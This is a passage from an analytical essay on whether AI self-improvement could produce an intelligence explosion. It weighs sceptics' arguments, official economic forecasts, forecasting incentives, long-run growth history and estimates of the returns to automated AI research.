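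In a 2023 essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson lists what foom requires. An AI must find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method. The method must work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working through enormous gains. The AI must also become an agent with aims of its own. Each requirement makes foom less likely. But an intelligence explosion doesn't need all of them, since thousands of AI systems and people in several companies could produce one together, even if no system had its own aims. Hanson's strongest evidence is against one machine outpacing the rest of the world. It is weaker evidence against the whole industry speeding up, and he counts up to three times in history when tools that improved one another raised the growth rate of the world economy.

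### The slowest stage sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on what happens after a technology is invented. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject a "fast takeoff" and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

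Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four stages, each with its own speed: inventing AI methods, making useful products, deciding to use those products and reorganising work around them. When electricity reached factories, owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years and required new training, hiring practices and laws. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor also point to medical systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fail once hospitals use them on real patients.

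This account could be right about the economy without ruling out an intelligence explosion. A laboratory might build a superhuman AI researcher while most hospitals were still testing older software. To rule out the explosion, slow adoption must also slow the improvement of AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that it does. AI has learned what it can from the internet, he says, and must now learn by doing, so it can't improve much faster than people put it to use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

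The best reply is that AI research is unusual, because the companies that build AI systems are also the first to use them and don't have to persuade cautious customers. They could therefore go through all the stages far faster than a hospital could. Narayanan answers that these companies are still full of people, and that even in software engineering, which adopted AI early, the deepest reorganisation has hardly begun.

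Narayanan's position has become more explicitly conditional. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a system can't pass a law or win a hospital's trust by rewriting its own code. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

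Narayanan explained why in a note on a chart of automation that Anthropic published in September 2026. He distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress and setting off an explosion. People often assume that each leads to the next. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, and it's unclear how much better off their users are. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to specify.

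Narayanan's argument works only while humans still do that work in between. He accepts this, and says that people could lose control if self-improvement became a fully closed loop. He thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

### What 2025 and 2026 have changed

AI now contributes to its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) gives three reasons for caution in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*: METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, Anthropic commissioned the report, and the company removed the most useful evidence from the published version shortly before its planned stock-market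 flotation. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect, but not that it exists.

Two other claims are weaker now than when they were made. Chollet wrote in 2017 that every AI system was specialised in an extremely narrow task, which was true of go programs but isn't true of current language models. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Nobody has built it yet, but his forecast is much harder to defend now that AI systems can do work that takes experts hours.

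The evidence has not settled whether AI self-improvement would sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep going unaided. Faster research at Anthropic is compatible with this estimate, because the company still employs researchers and keeps adding chips. Thorstad's main doubt also remains, because a year or two of acceleration can't show that the acceleration would last.

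No one has shown that companies can do without people, either. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their early tests in *At a glance* under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end, not even a translator's. Both claims are about current AI, so better systems could quickly overturn them. Narayanan himself thinks AI might soon overcome its present limitations as a researcher, and he rests his case on the harder problem of telling real scientific progress from mere output.

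## Why long-range forecasts leave it out

Forecasters can leave an intelligence explosion out of their predictions even if they don't share the sceptics' doubts about it. They have many reasons for omitting it, but only the rarity of breaks with past trends is a reason to think an explosion unlikely. The others are reasons not to discuss it.

### What official projections assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, projects that the American economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year after inflation from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). This figure already includes AI. In a January update, CBO (2026) expected the spread of generative AI to raise productivity in 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration slowed workforce growth.

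CBO makes a small allowance for AI. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points a year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, so 0.1 points would make it about 1% larger. CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect beyond the coming decade.

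*The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the Washington think tank AEI, contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8% annual growth with the 3% that the Trump administration expects. Even the higher figure is a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2024) starts from the agency's ten-year projections and extends most of the same concepts for another 20 years. CBO also publishes alternative scenarios. In the 2024 set, which American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* describes, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster or slower than in the main projection. The slower rate would leave output in 2054 about 14% lower. That matters a great deal for the national debt, but the range is narrow for anyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously.

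CBO's staff know that AI might matter more than this. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, which the agency published in December 2024, compares AI's potential to transform society with that of earlier technological advances, in a passage quoted by the House Budget Committee (2024). According to the report's abstract, the direction, size and timing of the effects on the budget are all uncertain. CBO can consistently believe that AI could transform society and add only 0.1 points to its forecast, because the forecast describes a middling outcome, not the full range of possibilities.

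Economists who set out to study larger effects have also stayed fairly close to past experience. Dynan and colleagues, one of whom used to run CBO, examine four scenarios for the next 30 years. In three of them, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than CBO projects. In the fourth, the boldest, it grows one point faster, the unemployment rate rises by two points, many other people leave the workforce, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. An economy that grows one point faster for 30 years ends up about a third larger than it would have otherwise.

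Dynan and colleagues don't offer these scenarios as predictions, and they decline to give them probabilities because doing so seems "exceedingly difficult". They also describe but set aside the possibilities that AI could have little effect, that it could help lower earners most, and that people could use the gains to work less. All three would be easier for a government to cope with than the boldest scenario.

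*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, covers ten years and includes less familiar effects, such as longer lives and higher defence spending. Its projected deficits depend far more on the assumed rate of economic growth than on anything else, and growth is the assumption that an intelligence explosion could change most.

Population forecasters look further ahead. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects births, deaths and migration up to 2100 and gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century. A decade earlier, the UN had put the chance that growth would end by 2100 at around 30%. The estimate rose largely because a familiar trend changed: births fell faster than expected in some of the most populous countries. Such probabilities depend on the model used, so they can't cover a development that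 the modellers haven't included.

Some forecasts do include a break in the trend. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: AI progress could slow down, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that become superhuman programmers in 2027 and improve themselves into superintelligences within a year or two. But both are forecasts about AI that concentrate on the next few years, and someone who wants to know about pensions in 2050 will probably consult a different kind of document.

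### Models built from the past

Many forecasters would say that they leave out an explosion because their models can't produce one. CBO's method shows why. The agency uses a version of a growth model that the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In its simplest form, the model is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. The exponent α is often about one third. At that value, if a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only about 26%, because there are fewer workers per machine. Investment alone can't keep such an economy growing quickly, so long-run growth in output per worker depends on rising productivity.

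The model doesn't explain where productivity comes from, so the forecaster has to supply its growth rate. Betz (2025), an economist at CBO, explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast* that the agency takes a weighted average of productivity growth over the past 25 years, then adjusts for policies or economic changes that differ greatly from what happened in those years. There was no intelligence explosion in that period, so the average can't predict one.

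A forecaster could reasonably defend using models that stay close to past data. People can check how well such models have predicted before, and if forecasters could add any event they found plausible, their projections would depend on what each of them happened to imagine. But when these models don't project an intelligence explosion, that isn't evidence against one, because the forecaster ruled it out before doing the calculation.

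Even a standard growth model would produce very different results if machines could do every job that people do. Companies could then expand the workforce by building more machines, so *L* would grow along with *K*. Doubling both doubles output, so investment would no longer have diminishing returns. A rise in *A* would then increase the growth rate, because the machines would produce more output to invest in further machines. Growth would accelerate for as long as *A* kept rising. Whether machines will be able to do every job is a question about AI that can't be answered from the historical data used in the standard model.

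CBO's model makes an explosion easy to leave out, but the agency's economists choose the inputs and can adjust them for new developments. Betz explains that CBO has adjusted its productivity forecast for a surge in immigration, because the new workers were younger and less educated on average but also included more scientists and engineers. The agency could also adjust for AI by more than 0.1 points if its economists thought the evidence justified it.

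### What an official baseline is for

Government forecasters have another defence, which is that a baseline is meant for measuring the effects of new laws. Congress uses CBO's projections to work out what a bill would cost, so the agency assumes that existing laws will stay in force and that changes already written into them will happen. For example, current law lets taxpayers deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes but lowers the limit to $10,000 after 2029. CBO includes the drop even if its staff suspect that Congress will prevent it. If CBO included guesses about future laws, Congress could no longer see what difference a bill would make.

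This is a good reason to assume the law won't change, but it doesn't apply to technology. CBO doesn't assume technology will stop improving, and couldn't sensibly do so, because rising productivity is one of the main reasons the economy grows.

A better defence is that CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which hardly depends on the extremes. In a list of 99 equally likely futures, ordered from the slowest-growing economy to the fastest, the middle one is number 50. If the fastest 20 all contain an intelligence explosion, growth in number 50 is the same whether growth in those 20 reaches 4% or 40%. A forecaster can therefore take an explosion seriously and still publish a middle estimate that does not reflect it.

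The range around the estimate is more informative than the estimate itself. CBO gives about a two-thirds chance that growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the remaining third divides evenly, there is a one-in-six chance of growth above 5.1%, with no limit on how far above. Someone who gives an explosive economy by 2036 a 10% chance could therefore accept every number in this forecast. It is a mistake to read the middle of the forecast, or even the whole range, as covering everything that might happen.

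### Questions that nobody can settle

People who run forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, so they could reasonably prefer a question about unemployment to "Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2050?" Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" for anything from a few years of rapid progress to growth that reaches infinity, so two forecasters could agree about everything that happened before 2050 and still disagree about whether one had occurred.

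A vaguely defined event can still be likely, and organisers can ask about something measurable that an explosion would probably affect, such as whether world output grows by more than 30% in a single year, or whether the Epoch Capabilities Index rises more in six months than it did in the previous three years. These questions are imperfect, because an explosion could happen inside a few AI companies long before it affected output, and benchmark scores could jump for unrelated reasons. Readers would still learn much more from forecasts on a handful of such questions than from a report that leaves the subject out.

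Another solution is to let a panel decide whether an intelligence explosion has happened. Economists forecast American recessions even though no formula defines one. A committee of economists announces the dates afterwards, sometimes a year later, and people accept its verdict. A panel could do the same for an intelligence explosion if it still existed afterwards and people still cared about the tournament.

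### Who collects if the world changes

That proviso causes a problem for anyone who pays or scores forecasters. The usual scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that an explosion has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 if she says 20% (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04) and 0.20 if she says 0% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0), so she expects to do better by reporting what she believes.

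Now suppose that the organisers will score her only if there is no explosion, because an explosion would end the tournament or make the prize worthless to her. Her penalty will be 0.04 if she says 20% and zero if she says 0%, so the rule that used to reward honesty now rewards her for denying that the event could happen.

Because of this incentive, a low number from a long-range tournament may not purely reflect what forecasters believe. That doesn't mean they lie. Many care about being right, and many never expect a prize for a question about 2050. The incentive is also weaker over short periods, because a question about next year's AI benchmarks will probably get an answer whatever happens later.

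Ordinary bets have the same defect, and one solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI had wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky could enjoy the money even if his prediction came true. The bet is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems, because repaying double after 13 years is equivalent to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and some people who don't expect human extinction borrow on worse terms. Economists who look for evidence of such beliefs in market interest rates face a similar difficulty.

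Forecasters also risk their reputations by predicting an intelligence explosion. John Maynard Keynes wrote of investors in *The General Theory* (1936) that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally", and forecasters face the same incentive. An economist who predicts an explosion that doesn't happen will look foolish alone, while one who predicts 2% growth and misses an explosion will have made the same mistake as nearly everyone else.

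Incentives can also favour bold forecasts. The mid-2025 blog post *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, whose author works for a company that builds language models, notes that *AI 2027* brought its previously little-known writers weeks of national media attention and appearances on two New York Times podcasts. People who run AI companies can also gain when investors believe that their products will transform the world. Concern for reputation therefore pushes government economists towards caution and some people in the AI industry towards boldness. These pressures don't change the probability of an intelligence explosion, but they are reasons to examine a forecaster's argument as well as the final estimate.

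### Life on the other side

Vinge gave a famous reason for not trying to predict what an intelligence explosion would bring. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that writers of realistic science fiction had increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could imagine new machines, but they couldn't write convincingly about minds much cleverer than their own. People can't expect to predict what a superintelligence will do, just as a mouse can't predict what a person will do. A forecaster who accepts this argument might describe only futures without an intelligence explosion.

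Vinge thought people could predict when the singularity would arrive, even if they couldn't predict what life would be like afterwards. In the same essay, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that ten years earlier he had argued that people could be more certain that a singularity would come than about which technology would produce it. The limit he described is therefore a reason for forecasts to say little about life after a singularity, but not a reason to leave out the chance that one will happen.

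Some aspects of the world after an intelligence explosion may still be predictable. A superintelligence would still need energy, its signals couldn't travel faster than light, and factories would take some time to build. These limits rule out some futures, though they don't help a pension fund decide what to do. Forecasters can also predict a good deal about the early stages of an explosion, when people would still be running the companies and making the laws.

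Pensions illustrate a more practical reason for leaving an explosion out. AEI reports that the main US retirement trust fund will use up its reserves in 2032, and officials have to decide whether to raise taxes, cut benefits or borrow. Their decision will matter enormously if there is no explosion, but may matter little if one makes everyone rich or kills everyone. They are therefore right to prepare mainly for a future without an explosion, even if they think one has a substantial chance of happening. A report that spent half its length on superintelligence would be less useful to them.

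I find it hard to fault this reasoning where a decision matters only in an ordinary future.

Leaving an intelligence explosion out of a forecast doesn't work for decisions that matter whether or not one occurs. In the boldest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the extra income goes to owners of capital, so a government that relies on taxing wages would miss most of it. Tax officials can prepare for that possibility now, and the economists conclude that policies that work across several scenarios would be especially valuable. Forecasters can also serve both readers who are planning for an explosion and those who aren't by adding a sentence to the ordinary forecast saying that it assumes no explosion.

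### Who has to prove what

The remaining reason does concern how likely an explosion is. Most things continue roughly as they were, and most people who predicted a complete break with the past have been wrong, so a forecaster can start from a low probability and ask for strong evidence before raising it.

Failed predictions of this kind go back more than a century. Fisher and Severini describe the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the 1960 population model projected that the population would reach infinity this year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for the mid-2040s,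 so his date can't be tested yet.

These failures are good evidence against trusting a curve just because it bends upwards, but weaker evidence against an argument based on what particular AI systems can do. Adams had no machine that could carry out research, and his coal figures had no obvious connection with the speed of thought. Also, if an event can happen only once, every prediction that it will happen earlier than it does will fail, even if the event eventually happens.

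Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society need strong arguments for that belief. They distinguish a strong version, in which transformation is inevitable, from a weak version, in which it is likely. The strong version requires a law of history, and Kurzweil tries to provide one. He accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but claims that a faster-improving one always replaces it, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Bostrom's weaker version requires only that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. Kurzweil therefore has to show much more than Bostrom does, and a forecaster who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance has to show even less than Bostrom.

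*you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* argues that nobody has given enough reason to believe the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, that AI will match the best human researchers. It doesn't claim that this will never happen. Research involves far more than writing code, including judging whether a result is real and deciding which question to ask next. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats superhuman AI researchers as a certainty.

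But the author concludes that "we don't have to worry about agi in 2027", which doesn't follow, because a claim that nobody has proved can still have a 10% or 30% chance of being true. Part of the author's evidence was that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5, which the author took as a sign that it had no model good enough for the name. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

### A century and a half of steady growth

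Economic history provides the most careful case for a low starting probability. Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet each changed daily life during that time, but none produced a lasting increase in the growth rate. One explanation is that new technologies replace older sources of growth as these run out, so growth would have slowed without electricity or computers. AI might likewise keep growth going without speeding it up.

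In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that this pattern was about to end. He reasoned that computers could make growth accelerate without limit only if they could easily replace other inputs, such as workers. If the economy were approaching that point, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should be going to owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Where a trend did run in the predicted direction, it was so slow that the economy would take roughly a century to reach that point.

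These tests are strong evidence that no economic singularity was close when Nordhaus collected his data. They are weaker evidence about an explosion that begins inside AI companies, because he collected the data before AI systems could do hours of expert research. Such systems could also improve greatly before they had much effect on national productivity.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

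Over longer periods, growth is rarely steady. World population took 123 years to double from about one billion in 1804 to two billion in 1927, then less than 50 years to double again. Further back, doublings took many centuries.

The economist Michael Kremer explained this pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so more people produce more inventions. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology led to more food and so to more people rather than higher incomes. These assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so population in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

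Kremer found that this fitted estimates of world population over most of history. He also tested his theory on populations that rising seas cut off from one another when the last ice age ended. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others, around 1500. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This is the order his theory predicts, though there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

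The pattern broke down in the twentieth century. The population took about as long to double from four billion to eight billion as it had from two billion to four billion, and its growth has slowed since the 1960s. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more inventors.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to the whole economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He built a model of growth with random shocks and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model allowed growth to accelerate, hold steady or slow down, and it fitted the data best when growth accelerated. When he ran it forward, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations.

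Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy might be unstable over the long run, though he didn't believe output would become infinite. He also showed that adding natural resources to the model could lead to collapse. There are also good reasons to doubt the date. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the early figures are largely guesses. The most recent figures are much more reliable, and they show slower growth than the model would have predicted.

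Hanson reads the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. A third jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

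If growth naturally accelerates, as in Roodman's curve, the steady growth of the past 150 years is an anomaly that needs an explanation. If history moves in steps, as in Hanson's model, steady growth is normal within an era and is almost no help in predicting when the era will end. The data from ancient times are too poor to settle which description is better.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI can be compared with particular technologies as well as with economies. AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, studied such technologies in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020). The investigation examined several dozen historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, looking for single inventions that delivered many years' worth of progress at once.

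The researchers found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this size, but the researchers had chosen many of them because someone suspected a jump, so a typical technology would have fewer. Over all the years studied, the trends averaged about one large jump every thousand years.

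This is useful evidence against assuming that technology always progresses smoothly. But it concerns single jumps, and an intelligence explosion might not contain any. AI progress could accelerate through dozens of ordinary releases, with slightly larger improvements and shorter gaps each time, and reach the same level of capability within a few years.

### Choosing what to compare

All of these records can produce a starting probability for a break by 2050, and the results are very different.

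| Comparison | Record | Chance of a break by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Eras of growth (Hanson) | Two changes, to farming and to industry, in about 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| Trends in technology (AI Impacts) | About one large jump per 1,000 years of each trend | 2.4% |
| Modern growth in output per person | No lasting jump in 150 years | 14% |
| Accelerating world output (Roodman) | Median date of 2047 in his simulations | More than 50% |

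The first two figures multiply the past yearly rate by the 24 years to 2050. The third uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that have never happened. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). After 150 years, this is less than 1% a year but adds up to 14% over 24 years. The rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally plausible, which gives unusual events a high starting chance, so a forecaster with good reasons to start lower would get a smaller figure. Still, 150 years without a break are not enough on their own to put the chance of one before 2050 as low as one in a thousand.

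A single record can support very different estimates. Hanson's eras give 0.5% if one counts years, but one can also count growth. He found that the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next began. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so one or two more doublings would bring the industrial era's growth to the level at which earlier eras ended. By this measure, a new era could arrive within decades. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested one within a century. Neither way of counting deserves much confidence, because there have been only two earlier changes.

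None of the comparisons matches an intelligence explosion exactly, either. The economic ones concern output, which might change long after AI did, and Roodman's date is for infinite growth, while an intelligence explosion could stop far short of that. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future often come down to beliefs about history, including how far ahead people should try to predict and what path technology usually follows. The range of figures supports them, because how rare breaks appear depends on the period and kind of event a forecaster chooses.

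Forecasters would do better to choose the past process that worked most like the one they are forecasting. The population growth Kremer studied had a feedback loop, in which people produced ideas and ideas supported more people. Growth stopped accelerating when families grew richer and had fewer children. AI could restore the loop, because a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. If that loop is strong enough, the long acceleration before the twentieth century is a better guide than the steady growth since. But adding researchers will speed up progress only if it more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

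## Whether AI research gains outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas

Most quantitative work on an intelligence explosion weighs the extra research that better AI would supply against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Jones's equation

Jones wrote the equation to describe productivity in a whole economy, and others have since applied it to chips, crops and medicines. For AI, it is:

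d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts research into progress.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help at any one moment. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

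The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the rate at which that team improves efficiency falls to 76% of its previous value (2^−0.4) each time efficiency doubles.

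A company can keep efficiency growing at a steady rate by hiring. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, it needs 59% more researchers each time efficiency doubles. The return to research, *r*, is λ/β, or 1.5 here. When a field grows steadily, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better algorithms halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *K* × *A*, where *K* is the amount of compute. Putting this into the last equation gives:

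growth rate = δ × *K*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only *A* can change. As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if *r* is greater than 1) and falls if λ is smaller.

The hiring example shows why. Doubling efficiency gives the company 100% more AI researchers. If β is 0.4, the company needs only 59% more to keep up its pace, so it speeds up. If β is 0.75, it needs 138% more, so it slows down.

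The table shows both cases, starting from a first doubling that takes six months.

| | *r* = 1.5 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) | *r* = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 11% longer |
| Time taken by the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 15 months |
| Doublings after two years | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Doublings after three years | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| Doublings after ten years | No limit after 46 months | 11 |

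In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 46 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year.

Even in the slowing case, eleven doublings would make AI software more than 2,000 times as efficient within ten years. A forecaster who is sure that *r* is below 1 can rule out this kind of acceleration, but not the possibility that AI will be very different by 2050.

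An *r* above 1 also doesn't guarantee dramatic change soon. How quickly growth speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.58, *r* is just above 1 and progress accelerates, but the doublings take 36 years to reach infinity instead of 46 months.

### Ideas in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured returns to research in several industries by dividing the growth rate of a field's output by the amount of research going into it. They found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. The 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from this paper.

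The fall in research productivity found in this work, which people often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, shows only that β is above zero. An explosion depends on whether β is above λ. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or roughly once every two years, while research increased 18-fold, which is about four doublings. So *r* for chips was around 5, far above 1, even though each researcher achieved less and less. If better chips had automatically supplied chip companies with proportionately more researchers, progress in chips would have accelerated.

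That figure doesn't necessarily apply to AI software, because ideas have become harder to find much more slowly in hardware than in other fields. It is also based on all research spending, including equipment. Chan and colleagues count only labour because they are asking what happens if compute stays fixed, and they note that this gives a lower *r*.

Bloom and his colleagues could study only fields where they could match results to the research that produced them. They wanted to include lighting, which has become far cheaper over the centuries. But its price fell because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out how to count all the relevant research. It is also hard to count all the research that has improved AI software.

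### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI examined how to measure *r* for several kinds of software. One was Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have continually improved. They calculated how much less computing power it needed over the years to play equally well, and compared this with measures of research effort. They estimated that *r* for chess was roughly 0.8, which would mean that progress in a fully automated Stockfish project would slow down.

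The estimate depends heavily on whether chess researchers include only the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on programs that play games. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nobody. Faster growth in research with the same progress gives a lower *r*.

Erdil and colleagues also tested whether their measures of research effort predicted progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0), as any sensible measure should. Often none did. Nobody thinks that chess programs improve by themselves, so the failure shows how little a few years of data on one program can reveal about λ and β.

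For AI itself, the most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the number of papers published in three fields with how fast each field's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9. The range they considered 90% likely was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The last two ranges include values well below 1.

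Paper counts leave out research that one field borrows from another. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", a way of linking a neural network's layers that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models rose about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, *r* is about 0.96.

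This method also leaves out the university research that OpenAI uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise *r*, perhaps above 1. But Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates should fall by a factor of three, to below 1, if AI companies automate the labour but don't get more compute for experiments. How far labour can replace compute is a separate dispute, but it matters more to the answer than the difference between 1.2 and 1.9.

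These studies, which put *r* around or above 1, rely on overlapping evidence, so they aren't independent confirmations. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden say that their own paper and that one both draw heavily on the same estimates from Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues took the range of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, although news reports have attributed it to Chan and colleagues. Repeating the range in another paper adds no evidence about *r*.

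### How soon progress would be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues used the estimates to project that progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

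With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. That could happen in a small field where people build on each other's work. But Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers.

If *r* is still about 1.4 but λ is 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of one and a half. That pace would still count as an explosion if it continued, but governments would have twice as long to respond. In the shorter projection, efficiency becomes infinite only two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the projection ends close to the point where the model stops making sense.

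### Whether more researchers are as good as better ones

Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the assumption that *L* = *K* × *A* accounts for the number of AI researchers but not how good they are.

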